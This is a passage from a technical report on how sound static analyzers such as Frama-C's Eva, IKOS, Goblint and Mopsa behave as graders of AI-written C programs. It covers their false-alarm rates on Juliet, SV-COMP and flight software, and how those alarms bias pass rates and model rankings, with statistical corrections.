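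Even `main` can suffer from this. Eva assumes that its argument count `argc` may be any integer, including a negative one, and that the argument list `argv` may be null. Bühler and colleagues recommend writing a separate starting function that builds realistic arguments and then calls `main`. Brat and colleagues give similar advice for analyzing a library with IKOS, which is to write a small program that uses it. A driver of this kind for `last` could be:

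```c
int a[100];

void test(void) {
    last(a, Frama_C_interval(1, 100));
}
```

An analysis that starts at `test` covers every length from 1 to 100 and raises no alarm. The array contains only zeros, which makes no difference to `last`. For a function that divides by the elements, the driver would first have to fill the array with arbitrary values, using Frama-C's `Frama_C_make_unknown`. A driver can also hide errors by providing too much memory. This one always supplies 100 cells, so a faulty function that reads `v[1]` when `n` is 1 would pass.

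A precondition, which formally states what callers must guarantee, can also restrict the starting state. Requiring `n >= 1` removes the overflow alarm from `last`. But preconditions can only exclude states that Eva already considers, so they cannot lengthen the two-cell array. The option `-eva-context-width` can lengthen the array, and `-eva-context-valid-pointers` removes the null pointers.

The generated state is also too narrow in one respect, since each pointer argument gets an array of its own:

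```c
int f(int *p, int *q) {
    *q = 1;
    *p = 0;
    return 10 / *q;
}
```

When Eva analyzes `f` alone, it reports no division by zero because it assumes that `p` and `q` point to different places. A caller that passes the same address for both crashes the program. A precondition cannot add this case to the analysis, so covering it requires a driver that makes this call.

Global variables have a similar problem. If the analysis starts in the middle of a program, their initial values are usually out of date. Library mode, `-lib-entry`, gives every global variable an arbitrary value unless it is declared `const`. This lets the analysis reach code that an unset flag would otherwise make unreachable, but it also discards everything the program guarantees about these variables. If the rest of the program keeps a global `count` below 10, library mode still raises an alarm at `t[count]`.

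### Missing functions

A program often calls functions whose source the analyzer does not have. A stub is a short stand-in for such a function. It can be C code or a contract, which states formally what the function requires, what it may change and what it guarantees.

If Eva finds neither code nor a contract for a function, Frama-C makes up a contract from its declaration. Bühler and colleagues call these contracts inaccurate and probably wrong, and recommend turning the warning about them into an error so that the analysis does not silently depend on them. IKOS instead assumes that every unknown function may write through its pointer arguments but does not change global variables.

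Both assumptions can give the wrong verdict. Suppose a program calls `get_index(&i)` and then reads `t[i]`. If IKOS has no source for `get_index`, it must assume `i` could have any value, and it warns about the read even if the real function only produces valid indices. If an unknown function instead sets the global variable `rate` to zero and the program then divides by `rate`, IKOS keeps the old value and can miss the error. It does warn about the call itself, but such warnings concern the reliability of the analysis rather than run-time errors, so a grader should count them separately.

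Good stubs remove many of these problems. The IKOS documentation's stub for `fgets` checks that the buffer size is not negative, fills the buffer with arbitrary characters, and returns either the buffer or null, because the real `fgets` returns null at the end of the input. But stubs take work to write. For BioSentinel, a small NASA spacecraft for space biology, Brat and colleagues wrote about 1,200 lines to model the underlying software framework.

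A contract can guarantee too little or too much. If the contract for the library function `time` does not guarantee that the function fills in its argument, Eva raises an alarm when the program later reads that argument. If a contract guarantees too much, Eva still relies on it, because there is no code to check it against. The user therefore also has to trust Frama-C's own contracts for the standard library.

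Leaving one clause out of a contract can remove most of the alarms from a report. Suppose a contract states that a function sets the global pointer `p` to the address of `y`, but does not list `p` among the variables the function changes. Eva compares that statement with the old value of `p`, finds that it cannot hold, and stops the analysis at the call, so it raises no alarms on the rest of that path.

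Missing data is harder to notice than missing functions. The *Frama-C User Manual* (Correnson, Cuoq and colleagues, 2026) describes assembling a project by starting with the file that contains `main` and adding others as Eva reports that they are needed. This can leave out a file that only sets the initial values of global variables, and Frama-C does not report it as missing.

### Why totals mislead

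One cause can produce several alarms. Bühler and colleagues give this example, where `x` and `y` are unknown:

```c
A = 100 / (x * y);
B = 333 % x;
```

When code divides by `x * y` and then by `x`, Eva reports that each divisor may be zero. The second alarm is redundant because `x` cannot be zero if the first division succeeds.

An alarm can also prevent later ones. After raising an alarm, Eva continues as though the operation had succeeded and, where it can, narrows the set of values it considers possible. Suppose a program uses an unknown index `x` to read from three arrays of ten cells each. Eva raises two alarms for the first read, one for each bound. It then takes `x` to be between 0 and 9 and raises no alarms for the other two reads. If the program obtained a new unknown index before each read, Eva would raise six alarms instead of two, even though all three reads are unsafe in both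 programs.

Because of this narrowing, an assertion can take the place of an alarm. If the programmer writes the assertion `x >= 0 && x < 10` before the reads, Eva marks it "unknown" and then assumes it holds, so no alarm about an array remains. A grader should therefore also require that no assertion is still unknown.

An earlier false alarm does not make later results less reliable. Bühler and colleagues extend the example in which `x` lies between -10 and 10 and the program reads `y = t[x * x]`. The array starts with 1, 2 and 3, and the rest is zeros. Eva raises its false alarm about a negative index, raises no alarm on the next line, `r = 7 / (y + 1)`, and then raises a second alarm at `z = 3 / y`. The second alarm is true, because `y` is zero when `x` is 2.

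A definite error has a stronger effect:

```c
int *p = NULL;
x = *p;
y = x / 0;
```

Eva raises one alarm, at the second line, and reports nothing about the third because no execution reaches it. Once the programmer repairs the pointer, the next run reports the division, so the total is still one even though the program has improved. In a longer program, a repair can even raise the total, because the analysis then reaches more code. Ranking programs by their number of alarms can therefore favour one that crashes immediately over one with a few doubtful operations near the end.

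Coverage figures help to detect this. In the sample summary with 143 alarms, Eva analyzed 6 of 44 functions, or 13%, and reached 588 of the 626 statements in them. The other 38 functions may be unused or may come after a point where the analysis stopped. Eva does not count a function as analyzed if Eva used the function's contract in place of its code. The companion plug-in Nonterm lists the instructions where Eva has established that execution cannot continue, which often indicates a badly configured analysis.

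The count also depends on how the analyzer reports its alarms. Frama-C prints identical messages only once, and one setting removes alarms from the log, although Frama-C still stores them as assertions. Frama-C can also export its results in SARIF, a standard format for analysis reports. Correnson and colleagues explain that this file has an entry for each property and that Frama-C cannot filter them. Counting the entries would therefore include properties that Eva has proved.

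Many programs can fail even when the percentage of checks with warnings is low. Brat and colleagues report that IKOS gave warnings on an average of 1.31% of checks in 13 BioSentinel applications, and that the analysis found about 17 real bugs. Eleven of the 13 applications had at least one warning, so they would fail if passing required a report with no warnings. One application accounted for 79 of the 172 warnings.

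### What a clean report still assumes

Recursive functions need particular care. By default, Eva analyzes the first call to such a function and relies on its contract for the calls it makes to itself. Eva does not verify the contract for those inner calls, and a wrong contract can hide a crash:

```c
/*@ assigns \result \from n;
    ensures \result > 0; */
int f(int n) {
    if (n <= 0) return 0;
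    return 1 + 100 / f(n - 1);
}
```

The contract says the result is positive, but `f(0)` returns 0, so `f(1)` divides by zero. If the program calls `f(1)`, Eva applies the contract to the inner call and finds the division safe. The outer result then appears to lie between 1 and 101, which seems to confirm the contract. Eva warns that it has relied on a contract, and a grader should not ignore that warning. Eva can also follow recursive calls to a chosen depth, which would expose this error. IKOS assumes that a recursive call may return any value and change anything in memory, which is safer but causes more false alarms.

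Strict aliasing is another gap. These are the C rules that restrict access to the same memory through pointers of different types. Compilers rely on them when they optimize, and neither Eva nor RTE checks them:

```c
int g(int *a, short *b) {
    *a = 1;
    *b = 0;
    return *a;
}
```

If the pointers `a` and `b` refer to the same place, Eva computes a return value of 0 for its default target. An optimizing compiler may assume that the write through `b` leaves the value at `a` unchanged, and return 1. Bühler and colleagues note that this problem has received little attention in critical embedded software because developers there usually switch off most optimizations. Other programs are often compiled with them on.

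Eva also analyzes only one order of evaluation, without warning, where C allows several. In `y = f() + g()`, for example, the compiler may call either function first. If `g` sets a variable to zero and `f` divides by it, the program crashes only when `g` is called first.

The analyzers also make assumptions about the environment. Eva does not account for interrupts, and IKOS assumes a single thread with no signals or interrupts. Eva's floating-point results are sound only if the program keeps the default rounding mode and the compiler does not rearrange calculations or merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction. A clean report does not prove that the program ends. Bühler and colleagues show a loop that starts with `y` at 50 and repeats `y = y + (100 - y)/2` while `y` is below 100. Because of integer division, `y` stops growing at 99, so the loop runs forever without a run-time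 error.

Finally, the proof applies to one type of machine. Eva assumes a 64-bit x86 processor unless the user selects another. On that target, a `long` has 64 bits, so multiplying two `long` values overflows only above about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. On a 32-bit target, the same multiplication overflows above 2147483647, so a program that passes on the 64-bit target may contain a real error on the 32-bit one.

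## False-alarm rates measured on programs with known answers

Several large collections of programs come with known answers, which are needed to measure how often an analyzer fails correct code. On one collection of short artificial programs, sound analyzers failed about 3% to 5% of the correct ones, but on real command-line utilities they failed almost all of the correct ones. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for C written by AI models.

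### Eva on the Juliet suite

The most detailed figures come from Juliet, a suite of small test programs that the US National Security Agency first released in 2010. Its C part has 38,802 test cases in 118 classes of weakness, according to Black's slides from the US standards institute NIST, *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*. A test case has about 200 lines, with one "bad" function that contains a bug and one or more "good" functions that do not.

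Maroneze (2018), in *Frama-C/Eva in SATE VI with Juliet 1.3*, describes a run of Eva, in Frama-C 18, on the test cases in 29 of these classes. A script analyzed the good and the bad variant of each case separately and sorted the results:

| Label | Meaning | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| ok | good variant without an alarm, or bad variant with one | 44,668 |
| imprecise | good variant with a false alarm | 751 |
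| unsound | bad variant without an alarm | 0 |
| timeout | analysis took more than 30 seconds | 0 |
| non-terminating | the program does not end | 3 |

Maroneze reports a precision of 98.3%, or 44,668 of 45,419 tests (excluding three that don't terminate). That figure includes both good and bad variants, but only good variants can draw false alarms. Each test case has one variant of each kind, so 22,711 of the 45,422 tests are good. Eva raised false alarms on 751 of them, a false-fail rate of 3.3%. The mixed figure makes any analyzer look better than it would as a grader. A tool that raised an alarm on every program would score 50%, even though it would fail every correct program.

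The false alarms came in clusters. In the first two folders of tests for stack buffer overflows, Eva labelled all 1,896 tests correctly, but in the third it raised false alarms on 34 of about 510 good variants, or 6.7%. Maroneze attributes most of the 751 failures to a few patterns that recur across the suite. In one, the program calls `snprintf`, a library function that writes formatted text into a buffer. Frama-C's contract for `snprintf` did not guarantee that the text ends with a null character, so Eva raised alarms when the program used the text later. In another, division-by-zero tests call network functions whose contracts are imprecise. Improving one contract could therefore turn dozens of failures into passes.

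The zero in the "unsound" row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the script counted any alarm in a bad variant as finding the bug, even a false alarm on an unrelated line.

### What the 3.3% depends on

The developers chose which classes to include. They left out many, such as weak encryption, because the weakness has nothing to do with run-time errors. But Frama-C's *SATE VI*, the documentation for a later run with version 19, also lists two classes in which every test led to unrelated warnings: calls with a wrong argument, and freeing a pointer that does not point to the start of its block. Neither class is in the 2018 list. Every good variant in these classes would have failed, so including them would have raised the false-alarm rate. The run also skipped C++ programs and tests specific to Windows.

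The developers ran every test with the same options, which were stricter than Eva's defaults in some respects and more lenient in others. For example, they switched on the alarm for converting a signed number to a type too small to hold it, because some Juliet classes cover that error. This caused alarms in Juliet's own support code, which generated random 32-bit numbers and then cut them down to 8 or 16 bits, so the developers changed the code to generate numbers of the right size. They also supplied C code for some string and mathematical functions, which can make Eva's analysis more precise than a contract would.

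A grader could reuse the options and the library code on new programs, but rewriting those programs until the alarms disappear would defeat the purpose of grading them. The 3.3% is therefore probably lower than the rate the same version of Eva would produce on unmodified code of this kind.

### Errors in the answer key

Other changes to Juliet were corrections. Some "good" tests contained undefined behaviour, and Eva was right to object to them. One contained a check meant to prevent an overflow. It took the absolute value of an unsigned integer, `data`, with the function `abs`, which accepts only an `int`. On a machine where `int` and `long` both have 32 bits, a `data` value of 2147483648 typically becomes -2147483648, whose absolute value is too large for an `int`. The check can therefore cause an overflow itself. In another group of good tests, a pointer outlived the variable it pointed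 to. A simplified version is:

```c
void *data;
{
    int intBuffer = 8;
    data = &intBuffer;
}
printf("%d\n", *(int *)data);
```

The variable `intBuffer` exists only inside the inner braces, so the last line reads memory that no longer belongs to that variable. The program may well still print 8, which helps explain how such a mistake goes unnoticed in a test suite. Anyone who trusted the label would have recorded a true alarm as a false one.

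In 2019, NIST found many more mistakes in Juliet while using it to evaluate Astrée and Frama-C for SATE VI, the sixth round of its Static Analysis Tool Exposition. Black and Walia's full report, also titled *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* (2020), describes several systematic mistakes in the test programs and thousands in the manifest, the file that lists where the known bugs are. AbsInt's *Astrée satisfies NIST's sound-analysis criteria* credits Astrée with finding "thousands of unintended defects" in the benchmark, but the NIST passage it quotes refers to the manifest, not the test programs. Black counts about a dozen systematic problems in the C code, although each may affect many tests.

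Mistakes of this kind are common in such collections. Maroneze (2019), in *SATE VI Workshop*, recalls that Frama-C found hundreds of errors in the previous round's material. Frama-C also found unintentional bugs in programs from a US military hacking contest, alongside the bugs planted there on purpose. When a large program comes with a list of known bugs, an alarm that matches none of them may still point to a real bug.

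### Why NIST's evaluation gives no false-alarm rate

Both tools satisfied NIST's criteria for sound analysis. A tool must claim to be sound and must produce findings for at least 75% of the sites (the places in the code where a given kind of bug could occur). A single incorrect finding disqualifies it. Black accepts false positives and answers of "I don't know".

AbsInt argues that the criteria also require a low false-alarm rate, because passing a correct site without an alarm counts as a finding. But AbsInt also says that a tool has to reach the 75% threshold in only one weakness class and one test case. A tool could therefore raise false alarms on most other correct code and still qualify.

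The published counts concern bugs. NIST considered 19,142 buggy sites and extracted 46,651 warnings from the far larger number in the tools' output. AbsInt reports that Astrée found all 18,954 buggy sites in the tests it was run on. This supports the claim that Astrée is sound more strongly than an alarm somewhere in the program would, but it does not show how many correct sites drew alarms.

### IKOS on Juliet and on flight code

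Hovhannisyan, Mirakyan and colleagues, in *Assessing Software Weakness Detection Capabilities*, tested IKOS on Juliet's memory errors. They report an average F1 score of 95.46% for double free (releasing the same memory twice) and 89.67% for use after free. The F1 score combines missed bugs and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of bugs found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed bugs. Very different false-fail rates can produce the same score. If a score of 89.67% came from 100 faulty and 100 correct programs, IKOS could have found every bug and failed 23 correct programs, or missed 19 bugs and failed no correct programs. For double free, it could have failed anywhere from zero to about 10 correct programs.

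IKOS missed some bugs, so the real rates lie below the top of these ranges. Hovhannisyan and colleagues attribute the misses to wide characters and widening in loops, among other causes. Widening normally adds alarms, but it can also turn a definite "error" into a "warning", which a study that counted only definite errors would record as a missed bug.

On flight software, NASA has published warning counts without ground truth. Arthaud's slides give these totals for IKOS:

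| Program | Checks | Warnings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paparazzi (drone autopilot) | 2,372 | 0 | 0% |
| GEN2 | 3,121 | 93 | 3% |
| AeroQuad (drone software) | 2,908 | 174 | 6% |
| CASS | 254,452 | 48,631 | 19% |
| MNAV | 430 | 83 | 19% |
| FLTz (flight simulator) | 1,302,470 | 1,076,730 | 83% |

Each share is an upper limit on false alarms, since some of the warnings may point to real errors. Only Paparazzi would pass a rule that allows no warnings. These figures don't show whether the other five programs contain real errors.

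The result for FLTz also conflicts with an earlier one. Brat and colleagues report that IKOS settled 91% of the checks in FLTz in ten and a half minutes, leaving 9% open. In Arthaud's run, the main analysis took more than five days and left 83% open. However, Brat and colleagues checked only for accesses outside a buffer and list FLTz at 144,000 lines, while Arthaud lists it at 91,000 and describes a version of IKOS with several other checks. Whatever caused the gap, a warning rate for IKOS on FLTz means little without the exact configuration.

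### Correct programs proved at SV-COMP

The annual Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, offers a more direct measurement. Each task consists of a program, a property such as "signed integers never overflow", and the expected answer. The 2026 edition had 36,402 tasks with C programs (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*). The competition separates correct programs from faulty ones, so one can calculate what share of the correct ones a tool proved.

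The results page of SV-COMP (2026) gives scores rather than numbers of proofs. A tool earns two points for proving a correct program, and Goblint, a static analyzer that uses abstract interpretation, earned points only on correct programs. The number of programs it proved correct is therefore half its score, provided that it lost no points by approving faulty programs. The table shows the results.

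| Property | Programs | Correct programs | Proved by Goblint | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signed overflow | Juliet | 3,078 | 2,935 | 95% |
| No signed overflow | main collection | 1,466 | 1,157 | 79% |
| No signed overflow | BusyBox | 35 | 2 | 6% |
| No signed overflow | coreutils | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Memory safety | Juliet | 1,438 | 1,387 | 96% |
| Memory safety | miscellaneous programs | 90 | 83 | 92% |
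| Memory safety | programs using allocated memory | 167 | 82 | 49% |
| Memory safety | linked lists | 106 | 49 | 46% |
| Memory safety | arrays | 185 | 53 | 29% |
| Memory safety | coreutils | 68 | 0 | 0% |

BusyBox and coreutils are collections of standard Unix commands, such as those for listing and copying files. On Juliet, Goblint left 4% to 5% of the correct programs unproved, close to Eva's 3.3%. On the other sets in the table, Goblint left between 8% and 100% of the correct programs unproved in the same year.

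Mopsa, another sound analyzer, also earned points for finding errors, so halving its score gives its number of proofs only where every program is correct. In one such set, the overflow tasks from coreutils, Mopsa proved 2 of 29. No other tool scored higher there, and Mopsa won the competition's category for software systems. In another, made up of programs that use the hash-table library uthash, Mopsa proved 25 of 27 free of overflow and Goblint proved none. Sound analyzers can therefore sometimes verify real library code, and the choice of analyzer can change almost every grade in a set.

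Frama-C-SV, an entry based on Frama-C, scored -636 points on the main overflow collection. Penalties for wrong answers must have outweighed the points it earned for proofs, so one cannot infer from the score how many programs it proved.

Not every unproved program drew a false alarm, since the tool may have run out of time or failed to process the code. A grader that demands a proof would fail the program either way. The properties also differ from those a grader would typically check. The overflow tasks cover only signed integers, while memory safety also forbids losing track of allocated memory, which is wasteful but not a run-time error. A grader that checks for every kind of run-time error would pass only programs proved free of all of them, so its pass rate could be lower than the rate for any single property.

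The expected answers can be wrong here too, but participants in the competition inspect the results and can challenge a task. The organizers exclude any task that changes after the set has been frozen. In 2026 they excluded 121 tasks with C programs, including ten of the memory-safety tasks for coreutils, of which 163 remained.

### Why the rates rise on longer programs

Length alone would raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose a long program were equivalent to several Juliet programs in a row, each with an independent 3.3% chance of a false alarm. A program equivalent to ten of them would have at least one false alarm 29% of the time, and a program equivalent to a hundred would have one 97% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide. False alarms with a common cause tend to occur together, so more programs would be free of them than the calculation predicts. But if the analyzer describes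 one part of a program imprecisely, it can raise false alarms in other parts, which separate tests would never show.

Longer programs also do different things. Some of Eva's false alarms on Juliet came from formatted text and network input, and command-line tools handle text and input constantly. Consider a function that copies a string:

```c
char *copy(const char *s) {
    size_t n = strlen(s);
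    char *p = malloc(n + 1);
    if (!p) return NULL;
    for (size_t i = 0; i <= n; i++)
        p[i] = s[i];
    return p;
}
```

If a test calls `copy("hello")`, an analyzer with a good model of `strlen` can determine that `n` is 5 and the new block has six bytes. It can then follow the six passes and prove every write safe. If the string comes from the user, `n` can be almost anything. The analyzer then has to establish that the block is one byte longer than `n`, whatever `n` is, and that `i` never exceeds `n`. Intervals cannot express these relations, so an analyzer that relies on them raises a false alarm at `p[i]`. The analyzer also needs a guarantee that `s` ends with a null character, which is the fact missing from Frama-C's contract for `snprintf`.

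Many programs include their own versions of such functions. According to NIST (2023), the report on the rest of SATE VI, the programs from the hacking contest had their own functions for allocating memory and handling strings, with unfamiliar names and sometimes different behaviour. An analyzer's ready-made contracts for the standard library do not apply to these functions, so someone has to configure the tool, or the tool has to analyze the functions' code.

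Correct code in artificial tests can also be unusually easy to verify. For SATE VI, NIST inserted 30 bugs into the database engine SQLite, along with a fixed version of each. In 14 of the fixes, a condition that was always false kept the dangerous operation from running. An analyzer that recognized this would have had no reason to examine the operation. A low false-alarm rate on such fixes would be weak evidence of a low rate on correct code that does perform the operation.

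The bug finders in that part of SATE VI, most of which do not aim for soundness, behaved similarly. As bugs became more complex, the tools found fewer of them and, for each bug they found, raised more false alarms on the fixed versions. NIST concluded that results "vary wildly across tools and test cases" and recommended testing a tool on the kind of code it will analyze.

### AI-written C

No published study yet appears to have run Eva, Astrée, IKOS or Mopsa on a set of AI-written C programs and then separated the false alarms from the true ones.

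The closest data come from the study of model-generated annotations described earlier. Eva could analyze 145 files and raised an average of 0.29 alarms per file, or about 42 in total. No file had more than three, so between 14 and 42 files had at least one, and 10% to 29% of the analyzed files would fail a rule that allows no alarms. The false-fail rate could be anywhere from zero, if every alarm was true, to 29%, if every alarm was false and each was in a different file. This range leaves out the files on which the analysis failed, and the study was about the annotations that models wrote, not how safely they write C.

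Until someone measures the rate directly, the best guide is the rate on code that resembles the task. A short function that works on fixed-size arrays resembles a Juliet test, so a false-fail rate of a few percent is plausible for a well-configured analyzer. A complete command-line tool is more like coreutils, where Mopsa and Goblint left at least 27 of the 29 correct programs unproved on signed overflow alone.

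## How false alarms change pass rates and rankings

The strictest rule fails any program with an alarm, so false alarms lower every model's score. They lower some scores more than others, so a worse model can rank above a better one.

### The pass-rate formula

Let s be the share of a model's programs that are error-free, and f the false-fail rate. If no faulty program passes, every pass comes from the error-free programs, and a share 1 − f of those gets through:

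observed pass rate = s(1 − f)

Suppose 80 of a model's 100 programs are error-free and false alarms fail a tenth of those 80. Then 72 programs pass, and the score is 8 points too low. The loss is the share of error-free programs times the false-fail rate, so if two models have the same false-fail rate, the one with more error-free programs loses more points.

Because a sound analyzer errs in only one direction, the observed pass rate is a lower limit on s, apart from chance variation. Graders that make both kinds of mistake give no such guarantee. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyzes language models that mark other models' answers as correct or incorrect. In one of its examples, the judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones, so it underrates models whose true accuracy is above 75% and overrates those below.

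### How a ranking reverses

If two models have the same false-fail rate, the better one still scores higher, although the gap shrinks. The ranking can reverse when the rates differ, as in this illustration with invented numbers:

| Model | Error-free share s | False-fail rate f | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

Model A writes more error-free programs than Model B but scores nine points lower. A would score higher than B only if its false-fail rate were below about 39%. The models' false-fail rates could differ like this if A tends to build linked lists where B uses fixed-size arrays.

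*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) contains data showing such a reversal. Three models wrote programs for 73 Python tasks from the RiskyPy benchmark. A separate language model judged whether each program worked and was secure, and the analyzers Semgrep and Bandit checked the same programs. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

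| Model | Works and is secure | Works and has no alert | Secure working programs with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 52.5% | 10.0% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.7% | 19.2% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 31.5% | 17.8% | 70% |

DeepSeek ranks first by the judge's verdicts but last by the analyzers' verdicts. Semgrep and Bandit are not sound, so some insecure programs also passed. If those programs had failed, DeepSeek would have scored about 7% and the other two models about 10%, so the alerts on secure programs are enough to reverse the order.

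The study is limited evidence about ordinary tasks because its benchmark includes only tasks on which analyzers had flagged a model's solution, which makes false alarms unusually common. The judge is also imperfect. On a sample of 50 programs, it agreed with one human expert 74% of the time and with another 72% of the time, though the two experts agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

False rejections can also mainly affect the strongest systems. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to trigger known security bugs, one rule-based grader rejected 56 of the 106 Linux successes by Codex with GPT-5.5, a leading agent. Weaker agents lost less, and the ranking changed.

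### How program length affects the score

The earlier estimate for several Juliet programs in a row also works for single checks. Suppose each check in an error-free program has the same chance p of raising a false alarm, independently of the others. A program with k checks then has no alarm with probability (1 − p)^k, so it fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With an illustrative p of 1%, about 18% of correct programs fail at 20 checks and 63% at 100.

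Models differ in how much code they write for the same task. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) gave five models 4,442 Java tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 83 lines per task and OpenCoder-8B averaged 27. A threefold difference in length could reverse a ranking by itself. Suppose model A's programs have 60 checks each, model B's have 20, and p is 1% for both. Their false-fail rates are then 45% and 18%. If the error-free shares are again 0.80 and 0.70, A scores 0.44 and B scores 0.57.

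Complete programs have far more checks than this. Mopsa performed 21,368 checks on `fmt`, a small coreutils program that reformats text, and proved 18,616 safe (Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné, 2024, *Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers*). If checks were independent, a correct program of that size would have an even chance of passing only if the probability of a false alarm on each check, p, were about 1 in 31,000.

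All-or-nothing test suites have the same weakness. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) describes a benchmark of scientific programming problems, each divided into steps. A model gets credit for a problem only if every step passes, so one wrong reference value fails the whole solution.

Checks are not independent. In *Sound Non-Statistical Clustering of Static Analysis Alarms*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2016) describe a loop that reads one array at five positions around a moving pointer, for which their analyzer raises five alarms. If the read with the highest index is safe, so are the other four. Across 14 open-source programs, 45% of the alarms depended on other alarms in this way.

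Such batches can greatly lower the false-fail rate. Suppose a program's 100 checks form ten groups of ten, and each group has a 1% chance of a shared imprecision that makes all ten checks raise a false alarm. The average is still one false alarm per program, but only about 10% of correct programs fail, instead of 63%. Longer programs still fail more often because they contain more groups.

On the other hand, p may rise with length, because longer programs tend to contain code that is harder to analyze. A grader therefore has to measure f on whole programs rather than calculate it from the average share of checks that raise false alarms.

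### Why more tasks do not remove the bias

Rerunning an analyzer with the same settings on the same program normally produces the same false alarms, whereas a language model used as a grader may score the same answer differently each time. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, split such a grader's error into a fluctuation, which averaging several runs reduces, and a systematic part, which remains. Nearly all of a static analyzer's error is systematic.

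Adding tasks reduces a different kind of error. A finite set of tasks may happen to be easy or hard for a model, and this sampling error shrinks as the set grows. For an observed pass rate P on n independent tasks, the standard error is

√(P(1 − P)/n)

In the first illustration, model A scored 0.40 and model B scored 0.49. With 100 tasks per model, the gap of 0.09 has a standard error of 0.07, so the comparison is inconclusive. With 10,000 tasks per model, the standard error is 0.007, so the gap looks conclusive even though the ranking is wrong.

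Error bars on published scores usually cover only sampling noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits this noise into two parts, one from variation in a model's answers to the same question and one from the choice of questions. A grader's bias belongs to neither part, so it can be large even when the error bars are narrow.

Feng and colleagues found that a grader reversed a ranking when, like a sound analyzer, it made errors in only one direction. The grader compared answers to questions with a list of accepted wordings. It rejected 42% of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. The researchers used its labels to compare ways of estimating how likely each answer was to be correct. Recalibrated estimates did better than the models' stated confidence under the grader's labels, but worse under human labels for the same answers.

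Consistent grading errors are also easy to mistake for a weakness of the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in a grading system for coding agents, 24 of which made it reject correct work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

### Correcting the score

If f is known, one can undo the bias by dividing the observed pass rate by 1 − f. This is a special case of a correction for imperfect medical tests that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Let q₁ be the share of error-free programs that the grader passes and q₀ the share of faulty programs that it fails. The Rogan-Gladen estimate of the error-free share is

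s = (P + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For a sound analyzer, q₀ is 1 and q₁ is 1 − f, so the estimate reduces to P/(1 − f). In the illustration, this gives 0.40/0.50 = 0.80 for model A and 0.49/0.70 = 0.70 for model B, which restores the right order.

In practice, someone has to estimate f by hand-checking a sample of programs, and the sample is usually small. If it contains m error-free programs, the standard error of the corrected score is approximately

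√(P(1 − P)/n + s²f(1 − f)/m) / (1 − f)

Suppose there are 1,000 tasks and the sample for each model contains 50 error-free programs. Model A's corrected score is 0.80 with a standard error of 0.12, and model B's is 0.70 with a standard error of 0.07. The data no longer support a ranking. Adding tasks would barely reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the small samples of error-free programs. Even with unlimited tasks, each model would need about 330 hand-checked error-free programs before the gap of 0.10 exceeded its 95% margin of error.

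These standard errors are least reliable for small samples. The usual 95% interval for model A would run from 0.57 to 1.03, although no share can exceed 1. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee, Zeng and colleagues therefore use an adjusted interval.

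*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much a small sample can matter. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimated infection rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the study used to assess the test included only 32 uninfected people.

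With a sound analyzer, there is a more efficient way to use the same effort. Programs that pass are already known to be error-free, so one can check a random sample of only those that fail. If a share g of the failing programs turns out to be error-free, then

s = P + (1 − P)g

In the illustration, two thirds of model A's failing programs are error-free. Checking 50 of the failing programs would give a standard error of about 0.04 instead of 0.12. This still requires a way to establish that an alarm is false, which can take too much work on large programs. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that with a 5% false alarm rate, checking a program of a few hundred thousand lines by hand would take several person-years.

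The correction also needs a separate f for each model. If a grader applied the average rate of 0.40 to both models in the illustration, A would get 0.67 and B would get 0.82. Dividing both scores by the same number cannot change their order, and here it widens the false gap from 0.09 to 0.15.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same effect with language models as judges. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with error rates shared across models put it 33 points behind. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that shared rates are valid if a verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. This condition is unlikely to hold for analyzers, because their verdicts also depend on how the programmer wrote the code.

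The false alarm rate, f, also depends on the task. In the data from Lunghi and colleagues, analyzers flagged 86% of DeepSeek's secure working programs on RiskyPy, but 36% on a benchmark of web applications and 2% on a third set. On the web applications, the most frequent alert concerned a network setting that the tasks required. An f measured on one kind of task can therefore be badly wrong for another. Sometimes the error is detectable. For example, applying an f of 0.60 to model B would give a corrected score above 1, so that f cannot be right for model B's programs.

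### What other scoring rules do

A grader can also count alarms or calculate the share of checks proved safe. The table compares the three rules for error-free programs, using a p of 1% as an example. "Grouped" means that alarms come in batches of ten, as described above.

| Checks in program | Pass with no alarm, independent | Pass with no alarm, grouped | Average alarms | Average share proved |
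|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 0.2 | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 1 | 99% |

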